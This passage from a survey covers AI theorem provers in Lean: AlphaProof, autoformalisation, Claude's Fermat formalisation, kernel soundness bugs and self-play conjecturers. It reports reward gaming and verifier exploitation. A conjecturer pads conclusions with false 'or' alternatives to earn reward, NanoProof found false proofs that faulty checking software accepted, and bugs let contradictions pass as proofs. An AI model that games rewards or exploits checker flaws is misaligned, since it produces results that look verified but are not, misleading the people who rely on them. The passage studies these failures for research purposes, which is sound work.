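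Long proofs easily fall into this range. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, the model chooses each one correctly half the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of a complete proof is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If training on shorter proofs with similar steps raises the model's accuracy to 70% per step, the chance rises to 0.7^20, or about 0.08%, and 1,000 attempts have about a 55% chance of producing at least one complete proof. Practice on easy statements can therefore help the model prove a much harder one, as long as the proofs need similar steps.

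Breaking the proof into lemmas (intermediate results) helps for the same reason. If the 20 steps form four lemmas of five steps each, and Lean checks each lemma separately, each lemma takes 32 attempts on average at the original 50% accuracy per step. The whole proof then takes about 128 lemma attempts instead of a million full-length attempts. But a person or program has to find the right four lemmas first.

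A program learning Go by playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Polu and colleagues point out that a prover has no such opponent, and that nothing in the basic loop breaks a statement that is too hard to prove into easier ones. The engineers therefore have to supply statements at many levels of difficulty.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, after testing it on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes the method.

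The team pretrained AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Mathlib proofs. For the main loop they needed far more statements than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about 1 million ordinary maths problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each.

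Many of the translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, the translation system correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems on its first attempt. But a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement in Lean, and AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it. The kernel checks either result correctly, so a bad translation doesn't put false mathematics into the training data. AlphaProof may still waste effort on trivial or irrelevant statements.

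For each statement, AlphaProof builds a tree of partial proofs. The network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and Lean runs the tactics and discards those that fail. In state s, the search follows the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) × π(a | s)^(1/τ) × √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Q is high when few steps seem to remain. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried tactic a in state s, and N(s) is the total for all tactics in that state. The second part of the formula therefore favours tactics that the network rates as probable but the search has seldom tried, and c and τ adjust the balance. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the prover must prove them all, so the search prioritises the one that looks hardest.

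A program called the matchmaker chooses which statement to attempt next and whether to look for a proof or a disproof. It favours new statements and ones that AlphaProof solves only sometimes. It lowers the priority of statements that AlphaProof always proves or keeps failing to settle, but it also gives a statement a larger search budget on the next attempt if recent attempts failed. In each training batch, 90% of the steps come from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs and 10% from Mathlib. These updates don't use failed attempts, so this system also learns by imitating its own successes.

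The main loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, the equivalent of running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 more TPU-days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains at test time. A language model and a set of programmed rules generate hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, including simplifications, generalisations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then runs its learning loop on these variants and the target. Even if it has almost no chance of solving the target directly, it may solve some variants, and training on those can raise its chance on the target.

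At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so the team had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggest 500 answers for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. With two to three days of test-time training for each problem, it then proved problems 1 and 2, as well as problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved.

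AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the combined score to 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The systems took far longer than contestants are allowed.

### Later provers

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) is a 671-billion-parameter language model that mixes explanations in ordinary language with Lean code. Its developers trained it by breaking theorems into subgoals and using reinforcement learning. With the most compute reported, it proved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems. But Hubert and colleagues report that it proved only 5.3% of a held-out part of PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. AlphaProof proved 27.9% of the same problems with two TPU-minutes of search per problem, although its network is more than 200 times smaller.

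Leang and colleagues later beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F with a model of only 4 billion parameters. Given 32 attempts per problem, it proved 86.1%, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They first trained it on roughly 800,000 Lean-verified examples, with proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2, a prover with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts added only modest gains, which they attribute to the quality of the earlier data. The result is good evidence for training on verified proofs, but weaker evidence that a prover can improve itself, because the small model learned so much from a larger one.

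Seed-Prover 1.5 builds proofs lemma by lemma. It can send a lemma to Lean, search Mathlib for useful theorems or run a Python program, and it stores each verified lemma for later use. Before reinforcement learning, the developers removed statements that the starting model proved more than three times under a small budget and those it never proved. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the success rate on the remaining statements rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average attempt also used fewer tokens, down from about 28,000 to about 17,000, and fewer tool calls, down from about 15 to about 10.

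The full system adds two more models. One writes a proof in ordinary language, and the other turns it into a Lean outline with unproved lemmas for the prover to fill in. If the prover can't prove a lemma, the system breaks it down further. The outline model is trained using both Lean, which checks that the lemmas would imply the theorem, and a language model, which judges whether they are plausible and easier than the original problem. The language model's mistakes can waste time, but Lean's kernel still rejects any invalid final proof. On the 2025 Putnam competition, the system proved 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours.

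In *OProver* (2026), David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues also train their prover to repair its mistakes. When a proof fails, OProver receives Lean's error message and some verified proofs of similar statements, and tries again. The developers train it on successful repairs and use reinforcement learning on statements it proves only some of the time. Every new proof also goes into the collection that OProver searches for examples, which has grown to 6.86 million verified proofs of 1.77 million statements.

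These projects use far more computation than most university groups can afford. Kripner and Straka (2026) released *NanoProof*, a small prover that follows AlphaProof's design, along with all of its data and code. They trained a model of 1 billion parameters from scratch and ran the learning loop for 45 hours on four AMD accelerators, using 96,967 statements that others had already translated into Lean. With 16 attempts per problem, the model proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems. By their rough estimate, AlphaProof's main training loop alone used 17,000 times as much computation as the whole NanoProof run. The loop can therefore work on a small budget, though NanoProof is not yet strong enough for Olympiad or Putnam problems.

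The software that connects a training loop to Lean has to be as reliable as the kernel. Kripner and Straka found a flaw in theirs. An older version didn't pass each step to the kernel, and NanoProof found 12 false proofs of miniF2F problems that this version accepted. Lean itself rejects the example they give. They changed the software and now check every finished proof directly in Lean.

### Gains from training and gains from search

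A high benchmark score may come from a better model or from more computation on each problem. AlphaProof's results in this table show how much more computation can add, since every row starts from the same trained network.

| Computation per problem | miniF2F test | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Held-out Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
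| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the IMO problems, 360 times as much search added about 10 percentage points. Training on variants added about 15 more, using up to 1,000 times as much compute as the longer search. The second gain comes from learning, but that learning is specific to the target problems. At 500 TPU-days each, the 258 IMO problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training loop.

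The main loop also made a large difference. The final network solves about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 steps of tree search. Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions couldn't match this even with far more search. Training therefore let the network solve problems that earlier versions couldn't have solved with a realistic amount of search.

Polu and colleagues made the fairest comparison, because they accounted for the computation used in training. They ran their expert iteration loop alongside a version that kept searching for proofs but never retrained the model. They then estimated how well that version would do if it spent all of the loop's extra computation on searching for proofs of the test problems. Expert iteration still did much better. This is direct evidence that training on verified proofs can improve results more than spending the same computation on extra attempts,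 although the experiment used a small model and covered only eight rounds.

OProver improved with each round of training. With 32 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter version went from 84.7% on miniF2F to 88.1% and then 93.3% over two rounds. Some of this gain could come from the growing collection of example proofs, but the examples seem to have little effect on miniF2F. When Ma and colleagues removed them with repairs already turned off, the score fell by only half a percentage point.

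Extra attempts at test time also helped the finished model, with diminishing returns. Raising the total budget from 8 attempts to 256, counting repairs, took OProver from 87.5% to 92.8% on miniF2F and from 6.4% to 11.3% on PutnamBench. On PutnamBench, it did better with 32 starts of up to 8 attempts each than with 16 starts of up to 16 attempts each. Starting over can help more than another repair when the chance of success is small.

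The gains from training are harder to isolate for ByteDance's provers. The first version, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025), proved 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems at its lightest setting. The Seed-Prover 1.5 prover, working alone and also at a light setting, proved 359 of 660, but it had new tools as well as more training. The full system proved 580 with longer searches and help from the two other models.

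Some benchmark gains may also come from familiarity with the problems. Leang and colleagues made altered versions of the miniF2F problems, and every prover they tested scored lower on these than on the originals.

As a prover improves, it gradually runs out of statements to learn from. By the end of AlphaProof's main loop, only a fraction of its 80 million statements had been neither proved nor disproved, and Seed-Prover 1.5 was succeeding on nearly 90% of its training attempts. Further progress therefore requires harder statements that the prover can still solve. Polu and colleagues suggested that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to generating such statements.

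## Turning human mathematics into checkable problems

Mathematicians have written down a huge number of problems, but nearly all are in ordinary language, which a proof assistant can't check. Autoformalisation automatically translates such text into a proof assistant's language. It could give a prover statements at every level of difficulty that people thought worth proving. The kernel, the part of the proof assistant that checks proofs, can't check whether a translation is faithful, so that requires other methods.

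### Szegedy's proposal

Szegedy drafted the fullest version of the bootstrapping proposal in July 2019 and published it a year later. He argued in the draft that people can reason mathematically about anything they can specify precisely, such as a computer chip or a physical model. A system that could learn to reason in virtually any branch of mathematics could therefore probably learn any formalised science. He would consider such a system a convincing demonstration of artificial general intelligence.

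A prover could try to explore formal mathematics without human texts. Szegedy expected three difficulties: engineers would have few formal statements on which to train and test the prover, its theorems might look like "alien mathematics" that people could hardly decipher, and somebody would have to formalise the whole field by hand for every new application. The prover would also need some measure of which theorems are interesting, and he knew of none.

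He therefore wanted to train a translator and a prover together, since each would produce training data for the other. Written proofs leave out many steps, and a better prover can fill larger gaps, so more of the translated text passes the checker. A better translator gives the prover more human-written statements to try to prove.

In the simplest design, the translator writes several formal versions of a sentence, the prover tries to prove or refute each one, and the translator trains on a version that is true but not trivial. Szegedy thought this was unlikely to work. The first translator might be too weak to start the loop. If the filter for selecting translations was too loose, mistranslations would enter the training data and make the next translator worse. The translator might also produce more and more statements that nobody could verify, or the system might master one branch of mathematics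 and never move into another.

His own design uses vectors (lists of numbers) as a halfway stage between text and formal statements:

1. One network reads an image of a page p and outputs a vector a(p), a guess at where its formal meaning lies.
2. A second network gives each formal statement s a vector e(s), placing statements with similar meanings close together.
3. The prover starts from known theorems and derives new ones. A third network chooses steps likely to bring e(s) closer to a(p).
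4. If the prover reaches a theorem s that is close enough and not trivial, the pair (p, s) becomes a training example for the translator.
5. The system retrains the networks and repeats.

The prover reaches every statement by valid steps, so a poor guess at a(p) wastes effort but can't introduce a false theorem. A poor guess can still pair a true theorem with a page that means something else. Szegedy called filtering out such pairs one of the weakest points of his proposal.

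The third network can also learn when the prover misses its target, because training can treat whatever theorem the prover did reach as the goal. Szegedy suggested starting the first translator by matching words. A starting library would have fewer than a thousand definitions, and people could list the usual names for each, such as "orthogonal" and "perpendicular". A book on the Kepler conjecture also contained a few hundred statements with labels that matched their formal versions.

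His plan put software synthesis after mathematics. A system that learns to program from descriptions alone can't tell whether its program does what the description asks. In mathematics, the prover gives at least a partial signal, because a translated statement that turns out to be false is probably a mistranslation. Once the system could reason well, engineers could fine-tune it for a programming language. It would then take an ordinary description and write a formal specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification.

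The draft predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning in the next decade. The published version was a little more cautious. A passage that Warrick Macmillan quotes in the mailing-list exchange *Agda and machine learning* (mechvel, 2020) says that automated systems would "rival" humans in the coming years.

### Translating, checking and repairing

The direct translation that Szegedy distrusted became practical within a few years. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy, found that language models translated 25.3% of a set of mathematical competition problems perfectly, a result they called surprising.

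Current systems usually work in four steps. A model writes a formal statement, the proof assistant checks that it compiles, some further test checks that it means the same as the text, and the model repairs whatever fails. Take the sentence "There are infinitely many prime numbers." A model might first write `Nat.IsPrime`, a name that Mathlib doesn't contain. Lean reports an error, and the model changes the name to `Nat.Prime`. The result could be this:

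```lean
import Mathlib

theorem infinitely_many_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p :=
  fun n => ⟨n, fun h => absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl n)⟩
```

This compiles, and the last line is a valid proof. But the statement is much weaker than the text. It says that for every number n there is a number p such that, if p is greater than n, then p is prime. The proof chooses p = n. Since n isn't greater than itself, the condition never applies and there is nothing left to prove. The correct version has "and" (∧) in place of "if … then" (→):

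```lean
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

A wrong type can do similar damage. Suppose the problem is to prove that x > 1.4, where x is a positive real number with x² = 2. If the model declares x to be a natural number, the assumptions contradict each other, because no natural number has a square of 2. The prover can then prove any conclusion, including x > 100.

A prover can catch some of these mistakes by looking for a contradiction in the assumptions alone. It can also try to prove each translation without the facts that the original text uses, as Szegedy suggested. The faulty statement about primes fails this test because it can be proved without any fact about primes. Szegedy also proposed translating the formal statement back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original. Many systems now use a language model for this kind of comparison, though the model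 can misjudge it.

If a person has already written a correct formal version, the system can test whether that version and the translation imply each other. The test needs a deliberately weak prover, because in ordinary logic any two true statements imply each other. A strong prover could "derive" the correct statement about primes from the faulty one by proving it from scratch. Researchers therefore allow only a few tactics, so the test rejects some correct translations that are worded very differently. A better prover will fill more gaps in written proofs, as Szegedy hoped, but it doesn't solve the problem of recognising faithful translations.

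Translators can learn by reinforcement learning too. In FormaRL, a method from 2025, a translation earns a reward if Lean compiles it and a language model judges that it matches the text. Training started from a coding model with 7 billion parameters and used only 859 problems, none with a formal translation. The model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 4.0% to 26.2% on ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems, and from 2.4% to 9.6% on another undergraduate set. The risk is that training will also reward any mistranslation that the judge regularly misses.

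StepFun-Formalizer, a 2025 model with 32 billion parameters, was trained on examples of formal knowledge and step-by-step reasoning about translations. Its first attempt passed a two-way implication test on 40.5% of problems in the FormalMATH-Lite benchmark and 26.7% in ProverBench. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 25.3% from 2022 because the problems and tests were different. But they show that small, specialised translators still got most statements wrong in 2025, at least by a strict test.

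Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) list "Is the formalization the same?" as the first of four challenges for large-scale autoformalisation. They describe the progress of 2025 as amazing but still reliant on translations that people had checked or corrected, and on detailed proofs written by people.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

A much larger result, a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, followed in August 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, relies on a large body of earlier work. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, set out to see how far the company's model Claude could get with formalising it. Anthropic reports that Claude finished the Lean proof in 11 days, working largely autonomously.

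Peng had built Prove2Me, the platform for the work, with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, Prove2Me keeps mathematical statements in a single tree and records which proofs depend on which, so people and AI agents can work on different parts at once.

According to Anthropic's log, the run lasted from 7 to 17 August. The version checked that month has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, Anthropic had made several unsuccessful attempts before those 11 days, which contributed about 7% of the final non-boilerplate lines. People also gave occasional high-level guidance.

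The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has funding to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem, compiled the code and checked it himself. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his project's blog, he explains that Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument. The new code covers only prime exponents of at least 17. Other mathematicians had already formalised the theorem for the odd "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so all odd primes are now covered. Exponent 4 has a short classical proof, and these cases are enough because every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime.

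Buzzard says that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the work, because number theorists were already sure of the proof. He thinks the work is important because it shows that an AI system can formalise thousands of pages of difficult literature from start to finish. His own project had £1 million for five years, and he wonders whether Anthropic spent more.

In this case the translation of the main statement is easy to check. A person can read it in a minute:

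```lean
theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0)
    (hc : c > 0) (hn : n > 2) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := sorry
```

In Lean, `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and the millions of lines replace it. Claude may have given some intermediate theorem an unintended meaning, but this can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks that the whole chain proves the statement above.

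The intermediate theorems are less reliable for other uses. A training set made from them would contain valid proofs, but someone would have to check how many of the statements express the mathematics in the original papers. Anthropic acknowledges that the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

### What the kernel guarantees

If the kernel works correctly, any proof it accepts derives the statement from the axioms and definitions by valid steps. The statement may still not be the intended one, as the example about primes shows. The proof may also use extra axioms, and the kernel may contain bugs.

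Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives an example of an extra axiom causing trouble. The security company found a mismatch in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. If the requested part starts at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original text. A user could prove by ordinary evaluation that the result was empty, and by running the compiled code that it wasn't. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean displayed a few lines of nonsense as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

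The kernel had worked correctly. The proof used a command called `native_decide`, which adds an axiom that amounts to trusting Lean's compiler. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and that list included the extra one. A training loop can guard against this by rejecting every proof that depends on an axiom outside an approved set.

Bugs in the kernel itself are more serious, and Lean's developers fixed several in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, so the bug didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

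Another bug did get past comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. According to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Three days after he published it, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

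Independent kernels offer some protection. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* confirms this for a different bug. The test exploits a collision, in which two different expressions get the same short code in the kernel's memory. Several versions of the official kernel accepted the resulting contradiction, but kernels that computed the relevant rule themselves rejected it.

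Cross-checking proofs with independent checkers works best against accidental errors. The independent checker nanoda didn't have the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, but it had an unrelated one. Lean (2026) reports that Kumar showed how to write a proof that exploited both bugs at once. An ordinary mathematician would hardly ever do this by chance, but a prover trained to get proofs accepted is more likely to find such a gap, as NanoProof did in its faulty software.

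Even so, mistranslation is the larger practical problem for now. Developers can fix a kernel bug once and recheck old proofs, but each new translation can introduce a new error. A valid proof of a mistranslated statement can still be useful training data, as it was for AlphaProof, but people can't rely on it to answer the original question.

### The forecast and the phrase "human-level"

By the end of 2026, the mathematical part of Szegedy's forecast looked strong. Language models could formalise a long research-level proof, and in November a researcher at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in Lean. Both happened well within the decade he had predicted. He was also right that one system could learn to translate mathematics into formal language and prove theorems, and that each skill would help with the other.

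The Fermat run took a different route from Szegedy's design, though. A language model wrote the Lean code directly, and the usual method described above doesn't use his vectors or page images. He preferred proof assistants of the HOL family, partly because Lean didn't yet have a large library. More importantly for the bootstrapping proposal, Claude already had broad abilities before it formalised Fermat's theorem, so its success doesn't show that formal mathematics produced those abilities, which was the bolder part of Szegedy's claim.

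Szegedy still held the main idea in September 2025, when he was chief scientist at Morph Labs and discussed it in TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). According to the episode's summary, he sees formal systems as a source of verified data for training models that could surpass human scientists in specialised fields. He also sees them as a path to safer AI, because the informal reasoning of current language models is open to error and subversion. His claim about specialised fields is narrower than the draft's prediction about general reasoning.

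In Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, the mathematician Michael Harris quotes Szegedy's published prediction of a "human level mathematical reasoning engine in the next decade" and objects to its terms, asking which humans Szegedy means. If the standard is a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, nearly all mathematicians fall below human level. If it is an average person, the prediction is far less interesting.

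Harris also doubts that solving problems is the right measure. He draws on a lecture in which William Thurston said that the important things in mathematics exist in communities of people talking to each other. Thurston's own geometrization conjecture shaped decades of research before Grigori Perelman proved it. A system that only proves the statements it is given contributes nothing to that part of the work, however hard they are.

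This objection doesn't refute Szegedy's forecast, because he mainly predicted that machines would solve problems. He expected human mathematicians to move towards posing interesting questions and giving the system high-level direction. But the objection does limit what the Fermat formalisation can show, since people supplied both the theorem and the proof strategy. Harris reports a harder challenge from his colleague Jean-Michel Kantor, who asks whether a computer could come up with the idea of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces that took mathematicians about a century to prove.

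## Provers that invent their own problems

A prover that has settled most of its training statements needs new ones slightly harder than those it can prove, and translation can supply only problems that people have written down. In self-play, a second model called the conjecturer writes new statements. A solver tries to prove them, and the proof assistant checks every attempt. The solver trains on its successful proofs, and the conjecturer trains on a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.

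In principle, a prover that invents its own problems is not limited by the supply of human ones. Polu and colleagues pointed out that a prover lacks an opponent, and a conjecturer can fill that role. As the prover improves, the conjecturer no longer earns a reward for the old kind of statement, which has become too easy, so it has to write harder ones.

Suppose a solver can't prove the first statement below. A conjecturer might write the second.

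```lean
theorem target (a b c : ℝ) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a := sorry

theorem easier (a b : ℝ) :
    a^2 + b^2 ≥ 2*a*b := sorry
```

A solver can prove the target by applying the easier result to each pair of the three numbers, adding the three inequalities and dividing by 2. Learning to prove the easier result therefore brings the solver much closer to proving the target.

Statements that a prover invents aren't translated from ordinary language, so they can't be mistranslations. But Lean's checks don't distinguish useful stepping stones from pointless puzzles, which causes most of the trouble with self-play.

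### Statements the solver can barely prove

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) built a Self-play Theorem Prover that acts as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related theorem. The prover then learns by ordinary expert iteration. The conjecturer learns from the earlier statements it wrote that the current prover has a low but nonzero chance of proving. *STP* uses "elegancy filters" to remove clumsy statements before the conjecturer trains on them.

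STP proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook dataset during a run that generated 51.3 billion tokens in Lean. The previous record, from expert iteration, was 13.1%, though comparing with an earlier record doesn't by itself show how much of the gain came from the invented problems. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model proved 65.0% of the miniF2F test problems, 23.9% of those in ProofNet and 8 of the 644 in PutnamBench. These were the best scores at the time for provers that write a whole proof at once, but later provers have far surpassed the PutnamBench score.

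STP also had weaknesses that matter more in longer runs. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tended to concentrate on particular topics even when it started from varied theorems, and its constantly changing training data made learning unstable.

### Adding a guide

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer to see whether it would keep working. They argue that earlier methods stop improving because the conjecturer learns to earn its reward without helping the solver. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, a guide that scores the quality of each new problem.

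They began with a large collection of problems that another project had translated into Lean, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. They removed statements that existing provers could disprove or easily prove, and picked 5,000 of the rest at random. They then removed those that GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, classified as unprovable, which left 3,323 target theorems.

The solver, conjecturer and guide all start as copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Each round has four steps:

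1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the conjecturer writes one simpler, related statement.
2. The solver makes 8 attempts at every target and every new statement, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide scores each new statement for its relevance to its target and for its clarity.
4. The solver trains on its successful proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. The conjecturer trains on its reward.

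The reward for a new statement is

R = R_solve × R_guide

Let s be the share of the 8 attempts that succeed. R_solve is 0 if s is 0 or if the statement is among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise it is 1 − s, so R_solve is higher for harder statements as long as the solver proves them at least once.

Suppose the solver proves a statement in 2 of 8 attempts, the statement is outside the easiest 30%, and the guide scores it 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then R_solve is 0.75 and the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A harder statement that the solver proves once and the guide scores 0.4 earns 0.875 × 0.4 = 0.35. A statement that the solver never proves earns 0, whatever its guide score.

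In the experiments, the guide gave each statement a raw score from 0 to 8, with up to 5 points for relevance, 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduced the whole score to 0. The training code then rescaled the rewards within each batch, so only their relative sizes mattered.

Some of the guidance came from outside the loop. The team fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, because the guide had used the required answer format only about half the time. They also read problems from a long test run, noted their flaws and changed the guide's instructions to score problems with those flaws lower. Human judgement about what makes a good problem shaped the reward, even though no person scored problems during the main run.

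### Results on 3,323 targets

For comparison, Bailey and colleagues tuned three reinforcement-learning methods on the same targets and kept the best one as a baseline. It trains the solver in the same way as SGS but without invented problems. Over 4 million generations, the baseline proved 1,977 of the targets and left the other 1,346 unproved. SGS proved almost 10% of those 1,346 in 8 million generations.

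That figure flatters SGS a little. The 1,346 are by definition the problems on which one particular baseline run failed, so a second run of the baseline would probably prove a few of them too, and SGS had twice as many generations. To compare the methods over the long run, the team fitted this curve to each one's results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of targets proved at least once after C generations, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the level that the curve approaches but never passes. C_mid is the number of generations needed to reach half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

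The fitted asymptote for SGS was 7% higher than the baseline's, and SGS passed the baseline's asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds. Because an asymptote is an extrapolation, the team tested the estimate's stability. When they fitted the SGS curve to random halves of the data, the asymptote had a standard deviation of 1.1%. Removing the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. Both figures are well below the 7% gap.

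After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had also solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves with four attempts at each (pass@4). This doesn't make the small model the better prover, because its total includes every target it proved at any point in training, after roughly a thousand attempts or more at each. The result is still notable for a small model, because drawing more samples from the untrained model did worse than SGS.

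All these figures measure progress on a fixed list of target theorems. The targets come from human problems, and the solver trains on its proofs of them during the run. A rising total therefore doesn't show how much better the solver has become at other theorems, or whether it could keep improving without such a list.

### How the conjecturer collapses

The team also removed parts of SGS to see which ones mattered.

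| Version | Result on the targets |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | Best, with a fitted asymptote of 67.1% |
| No guide | Fitted asymptote of 65.5% |
| Conjecturer sees the targets but never trains | Better than the baseline, worse than having no guide |
| Conjecturer sees no targets and has no guide | No better than the baseline |

The last row most weakens the hope of unlimited self-improvement. That conjecturer wrote many problems that were hard but solvable for the solver, yet training on them didn't help the solver prove more targets. Difficulty alone therefore didn't steer the conjecturer toward useful problems, and the human-made targets were needed to do that.

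Seeing the targets wasn't always enough either. Without a guide, the conjecturer began to write long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". The share of problems with such conclusions rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. A small invented example shows why these statements pay:

```lean
theorem padded (n : Nat) :
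    n * n = 7 ∨ n + 3 = n ∨ n * n + n = 5 ∨ n < n + 1 :=
  Or.inr (Or.inr (Or.inr (Nat.lt_succ_self n)))
```

The first three alternatives are false for every n, and the last is obvious. If the solver picks one of the four at random and can prove the last one, it succeeds a quarter of the time. R_solve is then 0.75, the same as for a useful lemma that the solver proves in 2 of 8 attempts. The conjecturer can keep the success rate low by adding more false alternatives, without teaching the solver new mathematics.

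The guide gives such a statement a score of 0. With the guide, the conjecturer's problems stayed about as long as the targets and kept about the same share of "or" conclusions. Late in the run, for one target about the sides of a triangle, it wrote a related problem that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is the kind of assumption needed to prove the target by cases. Without the guide, the conjecturer wrote a convoluted list of alternatives for the same target.

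The version without a guide gave the solver more solvable problems but proved fewer targets. Its asymptote was only 1.6 percentage points lower, not far above the uncertainty in the fit, and both versions clearly beat the baseline. Most of the gain over reinforcement learning therefore came from problems based on unsolved targets, and the guide added less. The collapse began only after about 4 million generations, so a shorter experiment could easily have ended before it.

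Keeping the conjecturer fixed, as AlphaProof does in its test-time training, also prevents collapse. In the SGS experiments, however, the solver soon learned to solve most of the problems a fixed conjecturer could write. The number of useful new problems then fell, and the method gradually became equivalent to the baseline.

Bailey and colleagues expect their fixed guide to run into a similar limit on the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to favour the kinds of problem that led quickly to solved targets. In their run, for the last 300 targets that the solver proved, it trained on more of the related problems as it got closer to each proof. This offers some support for the suggestion, because the related problems may have helped, but the pattern could also appear because the solver was improving for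 other reasons.

### When the solver loses variety

The conjecturer's reward also depends on the solver varying its attempts. A solver that writes almost the same proof every time will usually succeed in all 8 attempts or in none. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it has nothing to learn from.

Researchers measure variety with entropy, which reflects how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and is low when the model nearly always chooses the same one. Bailey and colleagues tested SGS with CISPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each attempt with the average for its group. The solver's entropy fell quickly, success rates bunched at 0 and 1, and the conjecturer stopped learning. The fitted asymptote was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play.

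Training the solver only on successful proofs of problems it proved at most half the time kept its entropy stable. The invented problems also seemed to help, since the same method lost entropy without them. The team doesn't rule out methods like CISPO but thinks they need an extra term in the training objective that rewards variety or keeps the solver close to its starting model.

### Rewarding the direction of learning

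A solver can learn very different things from two problems that it solves equally often. We can measure what it learns from a problem by training a copy of it on that problem and testing the copy, but this takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead estimates a problem's benefit by using the direction in which training on it would move the solver's parameters.

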